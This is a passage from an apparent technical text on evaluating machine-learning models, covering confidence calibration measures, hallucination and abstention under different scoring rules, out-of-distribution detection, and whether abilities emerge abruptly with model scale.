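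When evaluators reword problems, they should check that each new version has the same answer and difficulty as the original. They should report how many results changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, how many problems the model solved in every version, and how often its answers changed when the same wording was repeated. Using more problems makes the estimated difference in accuracy more precise. If chance changes one result in five, equally often in each direction, the 95% margin for that difference is about 16 percentage points with 30 problems and about 3 with 1,000.

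## Calibration of a model's confidence

A robust model can still be wrong in many cases, and its users need to know which answers to check. Most classifiers give a probability with each answer. This confidence is a useful guide if it matches how often such answers are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

P(answer is right | confidence is p) = p, for every p

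If a model is calibrated, we expect 80 out of 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence to be right. The probability that an answer with a given confidence is right depends on where the cases come from, so a model can be calibrated on one distribution and miscalibrated on another.

### Expected calibration error

Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, such as 80–90%, and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

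ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, and n is the total. Suppose a model's answers fall into two bins. One has 600 answers with an average confidence of 96%, of which 90% are right, and the other has 400 answers with an average confidence of 65%, of which 68% are right. The model's ECE is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8 percentage points.

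Binning can make this figure too low. If half the answers in the 80–90% bin have 81% confidence and are right 89% of the time, and the other half have 89% confidence and are right 81% of the time, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 85%. Its gap is therefore 0, although every answer's confidence is off by 8 points.

Chance makes the expected calibration error (ECE) too high. With 100 answers at 80% confidence, a perfectly calibrated model's observed accuracy will differ from 80% by about 3 points on average. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy, so chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling. Narrower bins hide less miscalibration, but they increase this error because each bin holds fewer answers. ECE figures are therefore hard to compare unless the bins and sample sizes match.

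### The Brier score and its parts

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. If half the photographs in a set show camels, a forecaster who gives every photograph a 50% chance of showing one is perfectly calibrated. The hump follower from the cow-and-camel problem is also perfectly calibrated, because it states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time.

The Brier score distinguishes the constant forecast from the hump follower. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. The constant forecast scores 0.5² = 0.25, and the hump follower scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

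To see where the difference comes from, group the cases by stated probability. Let w_k be the share of cases with stated probability p_k, o_k the frequency of camels among them, and o the frequency of camels overall. Then

Brier score = o(1 − o) − Σ w_k (o_k − o)² + Σ w_k (p_k − o_k)²

The first term is the uncertainty, which depends only on how common camels are. The second is the resolution, which is high if the forecasts separate photographs with many camels from photographs with few. The third is called reliability, although it measures miscalibration and should be low.

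| Forecast | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Right 80% of the time, states 80% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Right 80% of the time, states 95% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.1825 |
| Right 50% of the time, states 95% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2025 | 0.4525 |

The third forecaster's only fault is overconfidence, so replacing 95% with 80% would fix it. The last row shows the background follower after the change of photographer. Lowering its confidence to 50% would correct its calibration, but it would still be no better than the constant forecast.

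*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) notes that the Brier score is a proper scoring rule and ECE is not. If the true probability of an event is q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q. A developer judged only on ECE could reach 0 by forecasting the event's overall frequency every time.

### Errors that cancel between groups

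Overconfidence in some answers can cancel underconfidence in others, even if the ECE has no chance error and every answer has the same confidence. In the earlier label-shift example, where camels became rare, the hump follower's confidence still matches its overall accuracy. But it is too high for the "camel" answers, of which 31% are right, and too low for the "cow" answers, of which 97% are right.

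Checking calibration within a few obvious groups may miss errors in their combinations. Suppose a medical model gives every diagnosis 80% confidence. It is right for 90% of younger men and older women, and for 70% of older men and younger women. If the four groups are the same size, its accuracy is 80% among men, among women, among the young and among the old, so the miscalibration appears only when age and sex are checked together.

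Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated, within a tolerance α, in every group of a chosen collection. For each group G and each stated probability p,

|P(event happens | case is in G and stated probability is p) − p| ≤ α

The groups may overlap, and they can include combinations such as older men. One way to calibrate a model within every group is to search for a group and a stated probability where the observed frequency differs from that probability by more than α, correct the probability for those cases, and search again. Correcting a share s of all cases by an amount g lowers the Brier score by s · g². If α is 5 points and the search considers only sets that make up at least 1% of all cases, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.000025. A search that starts from a score of 0.25 therefore ends within 10,000 corrections, provided it has enough data to measure the frequencies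 accurately.

The corrections can also make the model more informative. In the medical example, stating 90% and 70% instead of 80% lowers the Brier score for "this diagnosis is right" from 0.16 to 0.15. But someone has to choose the collection of groups, and groups outside it get no guarantee. The collection can't include every possible group, because the cases a model gets wrong form a group on which its accuracy is 0%.

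### Temperature scaling

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues brought calibration to wide attention in deep learning in 2017, when they found that newer networks were more accurate but overconfident. They tested networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a design from the 1990s, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%, while a modern 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%.

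Guo and colleagues connected poor calibration to training with the log loss. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. In one CIFAR-100 run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same images got worse. Calibration was also worse in deeper and wider networks and in networks trained with weaker weight decay, although Guo and colleagues did not claim that these were causes.

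Their most effective repair, temperature scaling, has a single parameter. A network computes a score z_k for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number T first:

p_k = e^(z_k / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even. In a two-class problem, T = 2.12 lowers a predicted probability of 95% to 80%. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on a validation set. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

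| Data and network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer ResNet | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ImageNet, 152-layer ResNet | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| 20 News (news articles) | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters (news articles) | 0.85% | 0.91% |

More flexible methods did not always work better. Matrix scaling, which has about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes, overfitted the 5,000 validation images and raised the first network's ECE to 25.49%. The success of a single parameter suggests that the networks were overconfident in much the same way across their answers. On the Reuters articles there was little miscalibration to correct, and the small increase in ECE may be due to chance or the choice of bins.

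### Calibration after a shift

Guo and colleagues drew their validation and test cases from the same distribution, whereas Ovadia and colleagues altered the test cases. They distorted photographs with 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities. In data on clicks on online advertisements, they replaced some features with random values. The table gives the median ECE over the altered datasets, with the upper quartile in brackets.

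| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% (28.8%) | 10.2% (16.4%) | 9.7% (13.5%) |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% (18.0%) | 7.2% (12.9%) | 11.3% (14.9%) |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% (11.0%) | 3.2% (5.3%) | 10.0% (14.1%) |

On the photographs, temperature scaling still helped, but ECE rose as the corruption grew stronger. On the advertisements, it did worse than no correction. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different starting parameters, so its confidence falls when they disagree. On the photographs, the ensemble did best, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

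A single temperature T cannot suit every distribution. In the toy problem, T = 2.12 corrects a model whose confidence is 95% but whose accuracy is 80%. If bad light then reduces its accuracy to 50%, no finite T can lower its confidence to match.

If a model stayed calibrated after a shift, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, so developers could estimate accuracy without labels. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods of predicting performance from unlabelled data, several of them based on confidence, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Most worked well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts, such as new camera locations. A method's success on artificially blurred images is therefore weak evidence that it will work on data from a new hospital.

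### Three measures of a language model's confidence

For a language model, "confidence" can refer to three different measurements:

- Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the text of its answer.
- Stated confidence is a figure or phrase in the answer, such as "I'm 80% sure".
- Agreement is the share of repeated answers to the same question that have the same meaning.

The probability a model assigns to one wording of an answer, the agreement among its repeated answers, and the confidence it states need not match. If a model has a 9% chance of writing each of ten wordings of the same answer, each wording has a low probability, but about 90% of its repeated responses will give that answer. Stated confidence is text that the model has learned to produce, and it may match neither the probability nor the agreement.

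Low agreement among a model's repeated answers can reveal guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such incompatible answers as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. High agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a model can repeat the same mistake. The word "DEEPSEEK" has one D, but DeepSeek-V3 counted 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so at least five trials gave the same wrong answer.

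Training can change how well token probabilities are calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 used multiple-choice questions, each answered with a single letter, to compare the model's calibration before and after reinforcement learning. Its plots show that the pretrained model was well calibrated but the later version was not.

The difference between the two training objectives is a likely explanation. Suppose the evidence supports four options with probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The expected log loss is lowest when the model gives exactly those probabilities. But if training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that picks options at those rates gets an average reward of 0.42, while one that always picks the first gets 0.60. Training on this reward therefore pushes the first option's probability towards 100%. The GPT-4 plots cover one model on one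 kind of question, so they don't show that all post-training damages calibration, or that it also makes stated confidence less well calibrated.

### Guessing and abstention

A language model with calibrated probabilities can still produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. For example, a model that reasonably gives all 365 dates equal probability for an unknown birthday will almost certainly be wrong if it writes one at random. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argued that, even under ideal conditions, models that predict text well should hallucinate.

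Kalai and colleagues extended this result to models that can say "I don't know". Consider N training examples about birthdays, all of them true, and let s be the share that concern a birthday mentioned only once. With probability at least 99%, the model's error rate is at least

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here δ measures one kind of miscalibration in the probabilities of whole texts. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is 0, the bound is about 18%. The number of birthdays that appear only once in the data matters because it indicates how many never appear. A database that answers "I don't know" whenever it has no entry would avoid these errors, but its δ would be large, because it would not reproduce the training distribution.

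Post-training could therefore teach a model to abstain, but common benchmarks discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability q of being right earns q on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess earns q − (1 − q)L on average, which is above 0 only if

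q > L / (1 + L)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a model with a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer should expect to gain by answering only when its confidence is above 75%. With a penalty of 9 points, the threshold is 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question so that a model can adjust how often it abstains.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. It also tried a consistency check, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from the reported scores without a penalty and with a penalty of 1, and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

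| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced wrong answers for every model but also reduced accuracy, so each model would score lower with it on an accuracy leaderboard. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) recommends reporting both coverage, the share of questions answered, and risk, the error rate among those answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check lowered coverage from 99% to 70% and risk from 28% to 13%.

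When the questions included the scoring rule, the models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although the models should have answered only when they were more than 75% likely to be right. They may have been overconfident or may have failed to apply the rule. The table is a poor basis for ranking the models because Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalize costs. The models also have newer successors.

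Later figures are available only second-hand. The website Live in the Future reports that Artificial Analysis measured 57% accuracy and an 86% "hallucination rate" for GPT-5.5 on its AA-Omniscience test. The 86% can't be a share of all questions, since the model got at most 43% of them wrong. If it is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly.

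*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that grading rewards guessing, but argues that this amplifies a baseline rate of hallucination that other limits and imperfect data guarantee. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* disputes the general claim that hallucination is inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. The two positions are closer than they look, since a model that abstains can avoid false answers but answers fewer questions.

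A more serious gap in the argument is that the SimpleQA experiment doesn't show that leaderboards caused the models to guess, or that new rules would lead developers to build better models. It shows only that the scoring rule changes whether the consistency check looks worthwhile. Claude Opus 4.5 left a third of the questions unanswered despite the same leaderboards, so leaderboards alone don't determine whether a model guesses. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) offers more direct evidence about training. In its experiments, moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

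Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a penalty in real questions. A model might abstain sensibly when a test states the penalty and still guess in ordinary use.

### Low confidence and unfamiliar inputs

Developers often use low confidence as a warning that an input is unlike the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's confidence reflects which of its known labels fits best. A network trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane "cat" if it shares the features that distinguish cats from dogs. A blurred photograph of a cat may get low confidence even though the training data contain many like it. In the toy problem, the hump follower would call a bicycle a cow with 80% confidence because a bicycle has no hump.

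A model's confidence carries some information about whether an input is unfamiliar. In Ovadia and colleagues' experiments on news articles, most methods were least certain on text from a completely different source. But most of their digit classifiers were highly confident about images from a collection without digits. The researchers also trained networks to identify 10 classes of bacteria from DNA, then tested them on sequences from those classes mixed with sequences from 60 others. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were right.

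An alternative is to measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and tested whether this distance could detect images of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the training task had not required any features that distinguish dogs from cats. In larger networks, using only the most informative features raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average. But choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar data, and the best features for one unfamiliar dataset worked less well on others.

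Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some harmful shifts, such as the change of photographer, which creates no new combination of hump and background.

### Evidence for a claim of calibration

Developers who claim that a model is calibrated should say which measure of confidence they mean and which distribution the claim covers, such as questions of a given kind asked with a given prompt. To test the claim, they need labelled cases from that distribution, excluding any they used to choose the temperature. They should measure calibration again after further training, a change of prompt or a change in the population of users or patients.

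A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, should show how many answers each bin contains. To estimate the expected calibration error (ECE) that a perfectly calibrated model would have by chance, developers can randomly mark each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence, recalculate the ECE, and repeat this many times. They should also report the Brier score or log loss next to that of a constant forecast, because a model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

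Checking a model's calibration within groups takes far more data than checking it overall. With 400 answers at 80% confidence, the 95% margin of error for the accuracy is about 4 points either way. Checking five confidence levels in each of ten separate groups with that precision takes 20,000 labelled answers.

If a model can abstain, developers should report its coverage and risk at several thresholds. Before claiming that it detects unfamiliar inputs, they need to test it on several kinds of unfamiliar input that they did not use to build the detector. The test should also include familiar but ambiguous inputs, because a detector based on confidence is likely to mistake them for unfamiliar ones.

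## Emergence of abilities with scale

Emergence, unlike calibration, is a claim about a series of models of increasing size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave an influential definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They conclude that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating the smaller models' results.

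Three-digit addition is a standard example of emergence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Someone who tested only the largest model would learn that it can add, but not whether the ability had appeared suddenly, grown steadily or existed at every size.

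### Three claims in one definition

The definition combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- Absence: smaller models do no better than chance, on a test large enough to detect a low success rate.
- A sharp rise: performance climbs within a narrow range of sizes. In the addition example, the two largest models differ in size by a factor of 13, so the results can't distinguish a jump from a slope.
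- Unpredictability: a reasonable forecast from the smaller models would have been wrong.

A sharp change can be predictable, as when water freezes at 0 °C, and a gradual improvement can surprise people if nobody tried to forecast it.

Wei and colleagues describe one case in which experts recorded their expectations. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in its prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size up to 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested a different design. PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, beat chance without that redesign.

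The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion stayed near it. These models also differ in data and design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) therefore requires models that differ only in scale, and treats emergence as a property of a specific combination of model family, task, metric and prompt.

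### The stricter sense from complex systems

Krakauer and colleagues object that this usage has little to do with emergence as other sciences understand it. Their standard example is fluid dynamics, which predicts a fluid's behaviour from a few bulk properties, such as pressure and total mass, instead of the position and momentum of every molecule. Replacing many details with a few variables that still predict the system is called coarse-graining. They consider it the minimum for any claim of emergence and do not require an abrupt change.

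They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

- Growth in the number of parts produces a new organization with a simpler description.
- A rapid change, such as a phase transition, does the same.
- The system uses compressed internal representations.
- It finds new basic elements in which to encode regularities.
- Abilities from one task help to solve others.

On this view, a curve of test scores is never sufficient evidence of emergence. A researcher would also have to look inside the network and show, for example, that it had stopped storing sums one by one and now used a general procedure for carrying digits. Krakauer and colleagues add that training adjusts every parameter individually, using text that already contains much knowledge. They think "learning" is often an adequate word for the result.

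Either sense of emergence can apply without the other. A network could reorganize internally while its scores improved smoothly, or its scores could jump without any reorganization. The definition by Wei and colleagues is more relevant to a developer who wants to know what the next model will be able to do, and the dispute over it has mostly concerned measurement.

### How a metric can create a jump

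In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps come from the choice of metric. The argument has four premises:

1. The log loss per token falls smoothly as models grow.
2. The probability p of getting a token right equals e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly.
3. The test gives credit only if all L tokens of an answer are right. If errors are independent, the share of fully correct answers is p^L.
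4. Researchers test few large models, and use too few questions to distinguish a low success rate from zero.

With answers of ten tokens, the arithmetic is as follows:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

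Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% removes an average of three wrong tokens from each ten-token answer but adds only 11 points to the percentage of answers that are fully right. A further increase to 95% adds 49 points, though it removes only 1.5 wrong tokens per answer. On a test of 100 questions, a model with 50% per-token accuracy has a 91% chance of getting no answer fully right, so it would usually seem to lack the ability altogether.

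The same arithmetic makes the improvement in the addition example look less dramatic. If each answer consisted of three independent digits, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent. If errors cluster in the same answers, more answers are fully correct than the formula predicts, and the curve is less steep.

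They tested the argument on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact accuracy rose sharply with model size for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer, the improvement looked smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model's exact accuracy was above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. The match with the formula is good evidence for the argument, because the prediction could have been wrong. The smoothness is less certain, because they tested no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

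Schaeffer and colleagues analysed BIG-Bench with an existing emergence score, which divides the range of a series of results by the size of a typical step. Results of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 80% give a score of 80, while 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80% give a score of 4. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that a researcher had labelled by hand, two metrics accounted for over 92% of the cases: exact match, and a multiple-choice metric that gives 1 point if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, which makes it less likely that these two metrics dominate the list only because nearly all tasks use them. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

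In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo deliberately produced sudden jumps in measured ability in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted the photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct photographs seemed to appear suddenly at larger sizes. Networks that classified handwritten digits showed a similar jump when a group of up to five digits counted as correct only if every digit in it was classified correctly.

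These experiments prove that a metric can create the appearance of emergence. They do not prove that it did so in every reported case, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly leave room for real emergent abilities. They also warn about chance. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are some 88,000 combinations in which to find a jump. (The paper puts the total at about a million.)

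The argument is weaker for multiple-choice tests. The score on a single question flips from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes more probable than every other option. But the average over 1,000 questions jumps only if many of them flip at about the same model size, and the metric alone doesn't explain why they should.

### Complete answers and loss thresholds

Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact match can hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, log loss improved with scale even among small models whose scores were still near chance. But gradual progress towards a right answer may be useless in practice, since a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number does not arrive. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that the quantity that matters in practice may well be discontinuous.

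This reply supports the claims that an ability is absent in small models and rises sharply with scale, but not the claim that the rise is unpredictable. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the loss per token starts at 0.69 and halves with every tenfold increase in model size. For five models, each ten times larger than the last, the share of fully correct answers is then 0.1%, 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%. A developer who had measured the loss of the two smallest models could have forecast the other three results.

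In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) offer evidence that some thresholds remain under continuous metrics. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them at many points during training. They plotted performance against pretraining loss, the average log loss per token on the training text, rather than model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. Using loss is sensible because a small model with more training can outperform a larger one. For example, LLaMA with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 with 175 billion on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

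On eight of the twelve datasets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese examination set), and two sets of school mathematics problems, one in English and one in Chinese. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of MMLU and C-Eval with a continuous metric, the probability of the right option, and still found the threshold. Snell and colleagues also used a continuous metric based on probabilities and found a threshold on MMLU and on a test of common sense.

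Du and colleagues found that the Brier score improved before the threshold, but this was not progress on the task. The Brier score they used sums the squared errors over all four options, so a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model that puts 70% on an option chosen at random and 10% on each of the others scores 1.02 on average. It can improve to 0.75 by becoming less overconfident, without learning anything about the questions. A smooth Brier curve is therefore weak evidence that an ability grew smoothly, which also weakens the LaMDA result.

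Du and colleagues propose to call an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition has the advantage of covering both larger models and longer training. But losses on different texts, or with different ways of dividing text into tokens, are not comparable, so a loss of 2.2 is not a universal threshold. Extrapolating from the flat results of models with loss above the threshold would also have failed to predict it. Du and colleagues did not report a continuous metric for the mathematics problems, which require an exact final answer, so the original objection still applies to those results.

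### Random seeds

Most scaling curves show one model of each size, because large models are expensive to train. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studies many networks of each size that differ only in the random seed. In one task, the networks learned addition and then had to solve longer problems than those in training. At many sizes, they split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. Depending on which seeds are plotted, the scaling curve can be smooth or show a sudden jump.

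Suppose that a network scores 95% if it learns a task and 5% if it doesn't, and that 10% of small networks, 50% of medium ones and 90% of large ones learn it. The average score rises steadily with size, from 14% to 50% to 86%, although no individual network scores near 50%. A researcher who trains one network of each size has an 81% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 95%, which is equally likely to come before or after the medium size. Someone who saw only the averages would miss that each network either learns the task or doesn't, and someone who trained only one network per size could infer a critical size that doesn't exist.

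Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness in language models. They used the public Pythia models at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one task, which was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, some of the smaller models never succeeded. All ten models succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, and larger models learned the task earlier on average.

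Within a training run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The answer was a single token and the metric was a continuous probability, so the multiplication of per-token probabilities over a long answer cannot explain the jump. The jump happened during training, as in grokking, rather than between model sizes, but it helps explain the results across sizes if larger models are more likely to make it before training ends.

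The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it. This recovered most of the later performance, which is evidence that the earlier model performed worse because it lacked those patterns. The evidence is limited because the models are small, each main test used a single prompt, and the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on that same prompt.

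### Forecasting the onset

Whether an ability is unpredictable depends on the forecasting method. Extrapolating a flat line of chance results will always miss a later rise, but a better method may not. Snell and colleagues looked for one that uses only models still near chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task moves the onset of above-chance performance to weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data moves it further. The onset E, measured in pretraining loss, followed

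E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants to fit. To forecast when an ordinary model will succeed without fine-tuning, they extended the curve down to the handful of examples in a normal prompt.

The researchers fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and tested it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the loss at which they forecast the ability would emerge was within 0.1 of the true value. They then withheld the stronger checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, it could forecast an onset that required 4.3 times as much computing power as the strongest model it had used. The multiple was 3.9 for school mathematics, and 2.3 and 1.9 for the other two benchmarks.

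A factor of four is useful but small. The GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters took about 13 times as much compute to train as the one with 13 billion. The test was also retrospective. It used benchmarks that larger models had already succeeded on, and Snell and colleagues compared versions of the formula on those same benchmarks. They made one forecast that they could not check. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of a set of hard programming problems, and they estimated that a version with about 325 billion parameters would start to do better.

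In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when induction would appear in individual training runs of tiny language models. Induction is the ability to continue a repeated passage by copying what followed the first time. Thirty networks with identical settings acquired it between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Earlier in training, each network had formed an attention head that attends to the previous token. Once this head reaches a set strength, Howe's rule predicts that induction will appear about 975 steps later.

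Prediction ranges 300 steps wide, set using 15 of the networks, contained the true time for all of the other 15. Howe then finalized the rule and recorded it publicly before testing it on new settings. It was right for 10 of 10 networks in one setting and 9 of 10 in the other. A rule based on training loss ranked the networks equally well but typically gave only 50 steps' warning, so it was mostly detecting the change as it happened.

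Howe also tried to break the rule by testing it on ten networks that could not learn induction but had another reason to attend to the previous token. The rule gave a false alarm for all ten. Requiring a second sign, an early improvement in copying, removed the false alarms. Changing the learning rate or batch size changed the gap of 975 steps by a factor of about 2.3, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a proportional rule. The new rule was right for all five networks in another test, a result compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. The method needs a known internal precursor, and the evidence comes from a single author's work on very small networks. It shows that some sudden changes are predictable, but not that the same method could predict an unfamiliar ability in a large model.

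### Acquired or merely elicited

An ability can also seem to emerge because the test brings it out only in larger models. Researchers call the methods used to bring out an ability, such as prompts, examples and tools, elicitation. Suppose that two models get these scores on the same arithmetic problems:

| Prompt | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 2% | 50% |
| The problem after eight solved examples | 46% | 53% |

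With the first prompt, the ability to calculate seems to emerge. With the second, the small model can already do almost half of the calculations, nearly as many as the large one. The larger model mainly improved at recognizing the task from the bare problem, whereas the first row suggests that it learned to calculate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends comparing results with no examples, with a few examples and with instructions alone, and treating the choice of prompt as part of what the test measures.

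Using the same prompt for every model size can also be unfair in the other direction. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion parameters. In early work, fine-tuning models to follow instructions harmed those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon produced similar behaviour in an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design, so the first threshold depended on the technique of the time.

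Fine-tuning makes the distinction harder to draw, because it can teach a skill as well as bring out an existing one. Snell and colleagues do not know which happened in their experiments. The amount of data is a clue, since ten examples are unlikely to teach a model arithmetic, but thousands might. Even then, a gain can be trivial, because always giving the most common answer in the training data scores 2.6% on the school mathematics problems.

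Baherwani and colleagues inserted attention patterns from later in training into an earlier checkpoint, so their experiment is not a case of elicitation. The earlier checkpoint did not have the ability, although it seems to have had most of the components the ability requires.

Tool use raises the same problem. If only the larger models in a series can use a calculator, their jump in accuracy may be weak evidence of their own arithmetic ability. Researchers can report how hard they tried to elicit an ability, but no set of failed prompts can prove that a model lacks it, just as a failed attack cannot prove that a model is robust.

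### Evidence for a claim of emergence

To support a claim of emergence, researchers need a series of models with the same design and training data, at sizes close enough together to distinguish a sudden jump from gradual improvement. They should train models from several random seeds at each size and report every result, not just the average. If 30% of networks of a given size succeed, five runs will all fail 17% of the time, and ten runs will all fail 3% of the time. For the largest models, where repeated training is too expensive, researchers should limit the claim to the runs they have observed.

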